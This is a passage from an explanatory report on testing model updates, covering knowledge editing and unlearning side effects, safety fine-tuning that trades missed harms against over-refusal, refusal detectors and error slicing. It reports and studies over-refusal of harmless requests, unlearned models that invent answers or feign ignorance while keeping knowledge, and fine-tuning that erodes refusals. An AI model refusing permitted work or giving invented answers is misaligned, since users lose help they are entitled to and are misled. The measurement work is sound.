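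*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that evaluations have mostly tested whether the target knowledge is gone and whether general ability remains. Researchers often test general ability with a broad exam such as MMLU. Even the test for whether knowledge is gone can give the wrong result. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models for an experiment in which they ensured each deletion was real by retraining without the example. Standard tests of the models' outputs still missed many of the deletions.

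### Worse judgement of documents at the same score

Many deployed models answer from both their weights and documents that a search system retrieves. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether edits change which source a model follows when the two disagree about facts that nobody edited.

The experiment made 1,000 edits, one after another or in batches, to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It then tested 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the model had confidently known before. Each fact came with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's remembered answer. The others gave a different answer, either as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or with an unsupported appeal to authority. For a conflicting passage, the score was

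log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer).

A high score means the model follows the passage, a low one means it keeps its remembered answer, and a score near zero means it has no clear preference. After editing, the spread of scores for false claims fell by 36% with a cautious form of LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on to the weights, and by 38% with MEMIT. The average score only partly reflected this change because some scores rose while others fell.

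To measure the harm, Anand used *selective prediction*, in which a system answers when it is confident and otherwise abstains. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the risk at each level of coverage, with cases added from most to least confident. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

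Suppose a model gets one of four cases wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong answer is its least confident, the risk is 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 as coverage grows, and the average is 0.06. If the wrong answer is its most confident, the risk is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52.

| Change to the Qwen model | MMLU score | Rise in area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 0 |
| Random changes of matched size | 0.6250 | 0.0054 |
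| Cautious LoRA, 1,000 edits | 0.6275 | 0.1067 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 0.6050 | 0.1024 |
| Strongest random damage | 0.3725 | 0.0876 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 edits | 0.2750 | 0.1636 |

The random changes altered the same layers by the same amount as the edits but did about a twentieth as much harm as the cautious LoRA. General damage doesn't explain the result either, because random damage that cut the MMLU score to 0.3725 raised the area less than either LoRA or MEMIT did. The AlphaEdit result is weak evidence about the choice between memory and documents, because a score of 0.2750 is close to what guessing would get on questions with four options.

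In another control, training a more aggressive LoRA on shuffled answers reproduced the whole loss of spread after 100 edits. Fine-tuning itself was probably the cause, so Anand set aside the results for that LoRA.

Reporting the unchanged MMLU score to four decimal places makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. All the reported scores are multiples of 0.0025, so the test probably had 400 questions. If 12% of the answers flipped, the median in Singh's compression comparisons, the LoRA model could have lost up to 2.8 points without the test showing it. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was another warning sign. It rose from 9.80 to 28.96 with the cautious LoRA, but only to 11.49 with MEMIT.

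### Why confident errors are costly

Anand reports in the abstract that the error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after editing, while the overall error rate rose far less, but does not name the editing method there.

If a company lets its system answer that quarter of the questions and sends the rest to staff, users see only the system's confident errors. Out of 1,000 questions, the system answers 250, and the edits increase its wrong answers from about 54 to 86. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 and a staff review costs 5. Before the edits, an automatic answer costs 0.217 × 20 = 4.34 on average, which is less than a review. After the edits it costs 6.84, so the company would do better to send those questions to staff too.

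The area under the curve counts every error equally, but the cautious LoRA made the model keep its remembered answers more often, while MEMIT made it follow passages more often. In a hospital, wrongly keeping a remembered answer could mean ignoring a new drug warning, and wrongly following a passage could mean repeating a false claim from an unreliable document, so a team should weight the two kinds of error separately.

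Anand also ran a complete retrieval test. For any given question, the search system always returned the same three documents, so only the model could cause a difference in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with the cautious LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT. These figures don't predict accuracy in ordinary use, because every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one.

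The experiments used only two models, both with about 7 billion parameters, and the cautious LoRA result on Qwen comes from a single ordering of the edits. On a Mistral model, three orderings of the same edits raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149, so the evidence that the area rises is stronger than the evidence for how much it rises. The score also predicted which facts would fail in the retrieval test for LoRA but not for MEMIT, so it is more useful for comparing versions than for screening single answers.

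A simpler failure may matter more to teams that edit models. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits at their published settings, even though edit success stayed at 100% and the locality check showed nothing unusual.

### Kinds of failure

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared editing and unlearning on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They treated both as the problem of moving some answers towards a target while leaving the rest unchanged. The target is a new fact for editing and a neutral answer for unlearning. They arranged facts in biology, economics, history and physics from broad concepts to specific instances, and changed facts at each level.

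They sorted the failures in open-ended answers into six categories:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
| Change spreads to related facts | 35% | 15% |
| New and related facts contradict each other | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated tasks get worse | 18% | 10% |
| Model follows instructions less well | 22% | 18% |
| Model invents more | 5% | 4% |

The editing column adds up to 130%, so the categories overlap. The most common failure was changing too much for edits and removing too little for unlearning. The shares don't show how severe the failures are, which depends on the purpose of the update. Failing to remove an outdated job title does little harm, but failing to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon could do a great deal. A contradiction can be harmful because the model may give different answers to two people who ask about the same fact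 in different ways.

### Damage to related knowledge

Removing a model's knowledge of anthrax may also remove some of its knowledge of flu or vaccines. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. They took 584 topics from a test of hazardous biological knowledge, ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from these articles. They then tested a Llama 3 model after each of eight kinds of unlearning.

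Accuracy fell most on questions close to the target, and for nearly all the methods it was higher on questions further away. Earlier work had tested the same methods with MMLU and reported little loss. The models also still answered many questions on the topics they should have forgotten when the wording differed from the original test. A developer could therefore remove useful knowledge and leave hazardous knowledge in place, yet see good results on both MMLU and the original test.

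Multiple-choice questions can also understate the damage, because a model may pick the right option but be unable to write a sensible reply. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used keywords from harmful texts to write harmless questions, such as how virology relates to other sciences. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 10. None of the original models' replies received the lowest grade, which usually meant that a reply was incomplete or unintelligible.

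| Unlearning method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Harmless replies with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5% | 51.2% | 38.5% |
| GAKL | 53.5% | 51.6% | 75.2% |
| NPOGD | 53.5% | 53.6% | 31.7% |

With NPOGD, the model's MMLU score rose slightly, but the model gave useless replies to almost a third of the harmless questions. The RMU row uses a different model and forget set from the other three rows, so comparing it with them doesn't show which method is safest.

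Ko and colleagues also trained a program to search for harmless questions that the unlearned models would fail. It found 75 questions for the RMU model, and 98.7% of the model's answers to them received the lowest grade. Because the search selected questions that the model failed, this percentage does not estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

The researchers tried to repair the damage by retraining the LLMU model on the failed questions, but this brought back more serious errors. Harmful replies on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with one training method and to 90% with another. A team that counted only useless replies would have called both repairs a success. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning kept harmful replies at zero, but the researchers still found large gaps when they searched again.

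*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured how far the damage spreads when a model unlearns small sets of Wikipedia passages, using 100 such sets. After unlearning by gradient ascent, one Llama model's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target passages, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on distant topics. Distant topics make up nearly all of a model's knowledge, so a small percentage loss there can mean more wrong answers in total than the intended loss on the target passages.

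Some of the damage is predictable. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found the largest losses on the retained examples whose internal representations were closest to the forget set. Su and colleagues predicted the damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. For the same model and method, their predictions explained 57% to 71% of the variation in damage on a held-out topic.

Unlearning one fact may weaken another just because the two are worded similarly. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the target fact.

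The harm can also be concentrated in one group of questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) collected 4,000 replies to harmless questions close to the forgotten topics. Overall, 4.2% were refusals or repeated fragments of refusals, but the rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions about the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

### Refusing or inventing an answer

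After a model loses a fact, it can output "I don't know", nonsense or an invented answer. A test that checks only for the old answer counts all three as successful forgetting, although an invented answer is usually the most dangerous because people may act on it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. After unlearning with the RMU method, a model made up a description of the drug, while a model treated with another method repeated meaningless symbols.

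One study tested nine methods on questions about hazardous biology. The RMU model refused or expressed uncertainty on only 1.36% of the questions it should have forgotten. Further training to say "I don't know" raised this to 63.41%, but the model refused both the original question and one follow-up in only 26.17% of cases. The study's own method moves the model's internal state towards the one it has when refusing. With this method, the model refused 60.86% of the original questions, and refused both times in 45.42% of cases.

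A model that refuses to answer may still retain the knowledge. Models trained only to say "I don't know" could still pick many of the correct answers in a multiple-choice test. Models trained by gradient ascent often chose an "I don't know" option, but not because of its meaning. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with "I like the weather in California", the models chose that about as often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose either sentence at roughly the rate expected from guessing.

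These results come from one subject and two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns of both problems in models that also process images: invented answers, and refusals that hide intact knowledge.

### Checks to add, and errors still untested

The experiments suggest adding these checks to a test suite for edits and unlearning:

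- Ask about each edited fact in negated and true-or-false form, and score complete replies that the model writes without help.
- Test general ability after the full series of edits, with enough questions for the declared margin.
- Give the model conflicting documents about unedited facts. Measure its error rate at the coverage the product will use, and count ignored updates separately from accepted falsehoods.
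- Write harmless questions at several distances from the forget set, have the model answer in its own words, and score each topic separately.
- Sort replies to forgotten questions into correct answers, refusals, nonsense and inventions, then ask a follow-up question.
- Repeat the tests for harmful requests after every edit and every repair. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) notes earlier evidence that editing increases harmful replies, which the three standard editing checks don't measure.

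None of these experiments weighs the errors it finds by how much harm they would do. They show that unlearning hazardous biology damages related harmless knowledge, but not whether the lost answers include ones that people rely on, such as advice about vaccines or drug doses. They also test only models that answer questions. An edited model that can send payments or change medical records might act on a false document, but these experiments don't measure how often that would happen or how much harm it would do.

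## Experiments on safety training and other fine-tuning

A chatbot that must refuse some requests can make two opposite errors. It can fulfil a harmful request (a *missed harm*) or refuse a harmless one (an *over-refusal*), such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. Fine-tuning often reduces one error and increases the other, so a combined score can stay level while serious errors replace minor ones.

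### A level score and far more missed harms

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed some layers from small language models and then repaired the models with brief fine-tuning. They tested refusals on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

The original Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the harmless ones. After it lost a quarter of its layers and went through a repair that used no safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. The paper's safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered:

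- original: (97 + 49) / 2 = 73%
- repaired: (50 + 94) / 2 = 72%

The balanced score fell by one point while missed harms rose from 3% to 50%. Dhoka and colleagues point out that the score hides this shift and advise developers to check both rates.

Another repair of the same model raised the score by 9%, to almost 80%. It refused 9% of harmless prompts, which implies that it refused only about 68% of unsafe ones. A team choosing by the score would have preferred this version to the original, although it missed about ten times as many unsafe prompts. The score was a better guide for two repairs of SmolLM2. The one that refused 75% of unsafe prompts scored 77%, and the one that refused 43% scored 67.5%.

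Whether the first Qwen repair is worse than the original depends on how heavily a missed harm is weighted and on how many requests are harmful. In the table, each over-refusal has a weight of 1.

| Requests | Price of a missed harm | Cost of original | Cost of repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 20 | 111 | 1,006 |
| 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 200 | 651 | 10,006 |
| 100 harmful, 9,900 harmless | 20 | 5,109 | 1,594 |
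| 100 harmful, 9,900 harmless | 200 | 5,649 | 10,594 |

The break-even ratio is about 1 with the test's mix of requests and about 95 when 1% of requests are harmful. The lower two rows make the repaired version look better than it would in practice, because most real harmless requests don't resemble harmful ones and the original would probably refuse far fewer than 51% of them. A team would need to measure over-refusal on ordinary requests before using these figures.

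The 50% figure may also overstate the harm, because it counts every unsafe prompt that the model did not recognisably refuse. The researchers did not check whether the replies were harmful, and a model that has lost a quarter of its layers may give useless answers.

### Willingness to refuse and ability to tell requests apart

As with the triage model, an update can move the threshold for refusing or weaken the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with measures that psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. If H is the share of unsafe requests refused and FA the share of safe requests refused, then

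d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97% becomes 1.88. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A higher c means that the model is less willing to refuse anything.

| Qwen version | Unsafe refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
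| Original | 97% | 51% | 1.86 | −0.95 | 73% |
| First repair | 50% | 6% | 1.55 | 0.78 | 72% |
| Second repair | about 68% | 9% | 1.81 | 0.44 | 80% |

For a given d′, the balanced score is highest when c is zero and falls equally as c moves in either direction. The original model refused too readily and the first repaired model not readily enough, by similar amounts, so their scores match. With 100 prompts of each kind, chance could explain the fall in d′ from 1.86 to 1.55. The change in c is much too large to be due to chance, so the repair mainly made the model less likely to refuse.

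A new system prompt can have the same effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of safety instruction at three levels of detail. Between the vaguest instructions and the most explicit, which included a rule for uncertain cases, the average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41). For a model with these values, refusals would rise from 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of safe ones. These estimates are rough, because the automated judge agreed with a human rater on only 69% of 105 replies, and three of the models answered at most 30 prompts per condition.

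d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, varied much more between models than between prompts, so a high refusal rate is a poor guide to how safe a model is compared with others. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of harmful ones. A Qwen model of similar size refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of the harmful ones.

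### How the form of safety examples changes over-refusal

Safety training usually includes examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. A typical refusal contains a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of the danger. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the stock sentence alone, the explanation alone or both, and varied the number of safety examples. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused XSTest's harmless prompts.

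| Safety examples | Sentence only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 29% | 61% |
| 512 | 68% | 25% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 29% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 30% | 65% |

On AdvBench, every version in the table fulfilled between 0% and 3% of the harmful requests. As the number of stock refusals grew from 256 to 2,048, missed harms fell from 3% to 1%, but over-refusals rose by 32 percentage points. A developer who tracked only missed harms would have seen the slight improvement but not the rise in over-refusals. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the extra training would be worthwhile only if a missed harm were more than 16 times as bad as an over-refusal.

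Even when models were trained on explanations alone, increasing the number of training examples from 256 to 2,048 raised over-refusal from 35% to 46% in a Qwen model and from 32% to 40% in a Gemma model. Over-refusal was still lower than with the other two formats at every training set size in all four models.

Training only on explanations sometimes led models to fulfill more harmful requests. With 512 examples, a Mistral model trained this way fulfilled 12% of the requests in a second harmful set, compared with 3% when the examples also included the stock sentence. However, it over-refused 29% of the time rather than 52%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the two versions break even when a missed harm is weighted about 2.6 times as heavily as an over-refusal, so a team that weights it 20 times as heavily would do better with the version that refuses more. With 2,048 examples,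 the gap in missed harms shrank to one point, and the explanation-only version was better even at a weight of 20.

Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the fixed opening. When they began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the Llama model's over-refusal rate rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase is not a refusal. In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for "kill" questions fell only from 82% to 80%. The model had partly learned to refuse questions based on the word itself. A test set for over-refusal should therefore include harmless questions that use words common in the safety examples.

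### From counting worse answers to measuring their severity

*Preference training* adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer, and developers use it to make models more helpful and safer. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of a negative flip to this training, where answers are better or worse instead of right or wrong. It counted a negative flip whenever a judge preferred the old model's answer to the new model's. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new answer in 56.0% of cases and the old one in 24.1%.

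The method pulls the new model back towards the good answer only on examples where its own answer has become worse. It cut negative flips to 20.5% and left the share of improved answers about the same, at 55.8%. With a different training algorithm, it cut negative flips from 32.2% to 28.3%, but also reduced the share of improved answers from 50.0% to 44.1%.

FlipGuard gives a clumsy answer and a dangerous one the same weight when counting flips. A year later, OpenAI built severity into both training and testing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind GPT-5, which rewards each answer by

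reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A serious breach of the safety policy gets a safety score of 0 and therefore no reward, while a minor breach gets a safety score between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.45. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Its reward is 0.6, so the training favours it. The model also gains nothing from a bare refusal if it could offer a safe alternative.

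Yuan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary refusal training in two models that were otherwise alike, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. On openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, the new method produced slightly more unsafe answers. This would be a regression if judged only by the number of failures, but a second grading, of how much harm each unsafe answer could do, suggested that the additional failures were mild.

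They found a larger difference between two released models on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the unsafe answers from o3, which had refusal training, 42.7% could do moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3. At those shares, it would have had to give more than 2.9 times as many as o3 to produce more answers that could do moderate or high harm.

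The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 can't show how much of the improvement came from the training method, because the models differ in many other ways. The matched pair is better evidence. Human reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of the new method's answers than of the answers from refusal training. OpenAI ran both comparisons on its own models, and an OpenAI model graded the severity.

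### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a general model on their own data, such as medical notes or computer code. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that most well-meaning developers probably don't know they are releasing a less safe model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had fulfilled none of a benchmark's harmful requests fulfilled more than half of them after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

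Fine-tuning on harmless tasks doesn't always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on several tasks and gave each one 1,840 harmful prompts. In the examples below, task accuracy always rose, but the share of replies that an automated judge called harmful rose in some cases and fell in others.

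| Model and task | Task accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, yes-or-no reading questions | 42.1% to 87.3% | 9.4% to 17.1% |
| Llama 8B, science with worked answers | 48.1% to 74.1% | 5.1% to 3.6% |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 57.7% to 72.8% | 27.0% to 8.5% |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% to 86.9% | 27.0% to 48.7% |

A developer who judged the first update by its headline metric would have seen accuracy double and missed about 140 additional harmful replies to the 1,840 prompts. The last row is less alarming than it looks because, after training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen model often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a different fault from giving harmful replies and has different consequences.

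The choice of test questions can also reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Fraser and colleagues had already found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup altered the results.

The original developer's safety tests can't detect these changes, because the changes happen after the developer releases the model. *SafeTune* (2026) argues that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage, and provides a tool that runs seven safety benchmarks alongside tests of ability.

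### Ability lost through safety training

Safety training can also reduce a model's other abilities, a loss researchers call the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning score after safety training, counted as zero if the score stays level or rises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the safety data that made a reasoning model safer also reduced its general ability more.

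An average over several abilities can hide a large loss in one of them after safety training. In Kim and Kim's experiments, the Qwen model averaged 61.0% over six benchmarks after training on stock refusals and 58.7% after training on explanations, but its mathematics scores were 81.9% and 69.2%. A tutoring company that looked only at the average could choose a version that gets about one more mathematics problem in eight wrong. With the Gemma model, the explanation-only version was better at mathematics, so the result isn't a general argument against training on explanations.

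The survey defines the loss as inevitable, but other evidence contradicts this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that limits how far fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training. They compared the most accurate version trained with SafeLoRA to the most accurate version trained without it. For the smaller Qwen model, training on mathematics with SafeLoRA gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (79.1% against 72.8%) and fewer harmful replies (6.9% against 8.5%). For the larger Llama model, the result depended on the task. In mathematics, SafeLoRA more than halved harmful replies but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. In science, it lowered accuracy by 4 points, and harmful replies rose from 3.6% to 6.7%.

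*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and ability together instead of assuming that safety training reduces ability. The size of any such reduction, known as the safety tax, depends on the training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

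### How refusal detectors create or hide a shift

All these rates depend on software that detects refusals and harmful replies. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common ways to detect refusals: searching for stock phrases, using a classifier trained on labelled replies, and asking a general language model.

Phrase lists take little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss polite or indirect refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human readers found among 200 replies. It agreed with the readers on 77.5% of replies, while a trained classifier agreed on 90%. Phrase lists did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports 90.0% agreement on XSTest, compared with 96.3% for a classifier. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), the two methods gave refusal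 rates of 24.5% and 29.5% for the same replies.

A detector that makes the same errors on both versions does limited damage to a comparison. An update that changes how the model phrases its refusals can do more. Suppose both versions refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests. The old version uses stock phrases, and the detector finds all 90 refusals. The new version declines indirectly, and the detector finds 56% of its refusals, the rate in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. The new version then appears to refuse only about 50 requests, and the team wrongly concludes that it fails to refuse about 40 more harmful requests than the old one. On harmless prompts, the same mistake would make over-refusal appear to fall.

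Dhoka and colleagues discovered that their phrase list had missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which their Llama model used, so they corrected the list and rescored their results. The corrected list agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 replies and found 88% of the refusals. Its remaining errors are therefore unlikely to have produced the whole 47-point drop in the Qwen case, though they could have exaggerated it.

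*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that one detector can give a lower over-refusal rate than another before an update and a higher rate after it. For a base Gemma model, phrase matching put over-refusal at 0.4%, and Llama Guard, a classifier Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, put it at 3.2%. For the fine-tuned versions, Llama Guard usually gave the lower figure, so phrase matching makes the rise in over-refusal look larger.

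Language models used as judges disagree more about harm than about refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two of them grade the same replies from 21 models. The judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99), but their harmful-reply rates were correlated much less closely (r = 0.36). For one Llama model, one judge found harm in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%. A team that changed judges between releases could therefore see a tenfold rise in the measured rate of harmful replies even if the model had not changed. Most disagreements were about replies with disclaimers or partial help, which safe-completion training encourages.

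Results also depend on how a refusal is defined. Kim and Kim's judge counts a reply to a harmful prompt as compliance if it gives any of the requested information, even after a warning. For a harmless prompt, it counts a reply with a warning as a refusal, even if the full answer follows. Under these strict rules, some of the reported over-refusals may be useful answers with an unnecessary warning, which are a much smaller problem for users than flat refusals.

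Testers need to use the same detector for both versions, but the Gemma result shows that this isn't enough. They should also read the replies on which the verdict changed and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a detector that misclassifies replies in the new version's style can miss flips where the verdict stayed the same.

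## Finding the groups of cases where costly errors gather

The triage team could see the extra missed cases because it scored urgent cases separately. Smaller groups are easier to overlook. If all 50 extra misses involved patients who take blood thinners, the score for urgent cases would drop by 10 points, but the team couldn't tell from that score which patients were at risk. Teams can find such groups by naming them in advance from knowledge of what could go wrong, by having an algorithm search the errors, or by comparing what the two versions write.

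### Slices named in advance

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

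The paper calls this *hidden stratification*, meaning that a class contains unlabelled groups and the model does worse on some of them. Labelling the groups in advance can also reveal the problem. Another model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 that ran across the neck of the thigh bone. Those 81 were 13% of the fractures but accounted for about 7 of the 12 misses.

Different types of error can gather in different groups. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* studied models that look for abnormalities on mammograms. Dense breast tissue was associated with more false alarms but not with more misses. Misses were more likely where the tissue looked distorted, even after accounting for density, race and age. A team that broke down its results only by density would have found the group with more false alarms but overlooked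 the one with more misses, which are the more serious error.

If a team has few recorded cases of a kind, it can write them. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time, such as understanding negation. It uses three types of test:

- simple cases with a known answer;
- changes that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city with another;
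- changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding an insult to a complaint.

Templates turn one idea into many cases. For example, "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern in which the negation, verb and noun can be swapped for others. Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed on 76.4% of such sentences, and swapping a place name changed its answer in 20.8% of cases. In a trial, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. The tools date from 2019, but in 2025 the edited models that Liu and colleagues tested still had trouble with negation.

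### Turning a past failure into a permanent slice

Suppose the triage model once missed a man who had hit his head and felt fine but was taking a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more likely. The team can build a slice from that one case:

1. Write down what made it urgent: a head injury and a blood thinner, despite mild symptoms.
2. Turn the message into a template. Five accidents, four drugs and five descriptions of symptoms give 100 messages.
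3. Ask a doctor to check the correct answers.
4. Add similar messages that aren't urgent, such as a request to renew the same drug. Otherwise a model could pass by flagging every mention of blood thinners.
5. Write several more templates, because 100 messages from one template may all fail for the same reason.
6. Set a price for a miss, keep the messages out of the training data, and run them on every later update.

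Developers often want to train the model on the case it got wrong. They can train on some of the templates and keep the others for testing. If the model then passes only on wording from training, it still has the fault.

### Searching combinations of attributes

When a dataset records attributes such as age, language or time of day, software can search for combinations of them with unusually many errors. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool called Slice Finder. They present it mainly for single models but note that it can compare two versions if each case is scored by the new version's loss minus the old one's. A team can use the change in cost as that score. The search then works as follows:

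1. Take every slice defined by one attribute, such as "over 75" or "sent at night".
2. Compare the average score in the slice with the average in all other cases, and divide by the spread of the scores. The result is the *effect size*.
3. Report the slice if the effect size exceeds a chosen threshold and the difference is statistically significant.
4. Add a second attribute to the slices that did not qualify, giving slices such as "over 75 and sent at night", and test those.
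5. Continue until the search has found the requested number of slices or run out of combinations.

The tool doesn't subdivide a slice it has already reported, so it tends to report large groups that are easy to describe. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) made an exact search practical for datasets with many attributes by skipping combinations that could not score highly enough.

The effect size needs care when errors have very different prices. Its formula is

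effect size = √2 × (average in slice − average elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere).

For the urgent cases in the triage update, the average change in cost was +2.0 with a variance of 84. For the other cases, it was −0.005 with a variance of 0.04. The effect size is therefore √2 × 2.005 / √84.04, or 0.31. At the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, the tool would not report urgent cases as a slice, although they account for the whole rise in cost. A few costly errors among many unchanged cases produce a large variance, which lowers the effect size. Teams that search by cost should set a lower threshold or sort the slices by total added cost.

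The search also can't find a group that the records don't describe. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the attributes available to developers.

### Clustering cases by their content

Other methods group cases by content instead of recorded attributes. A neural network converts each image or text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use embeddings in three steps:

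1. A network trained on pictures and their captions produces an embedding for each case. It can also do this for phrases, so that a picture of a snowy road lies close to the words "snowy road".
2. A statistical model sorts the cases into clusters whose members have similar embeddings, similar correct answers and similar predictions. Using the answers and predictions helps separate, say, a cluster of misses from a cluster of false alarms.
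3. The software averages the embeddings in each cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands as the description.

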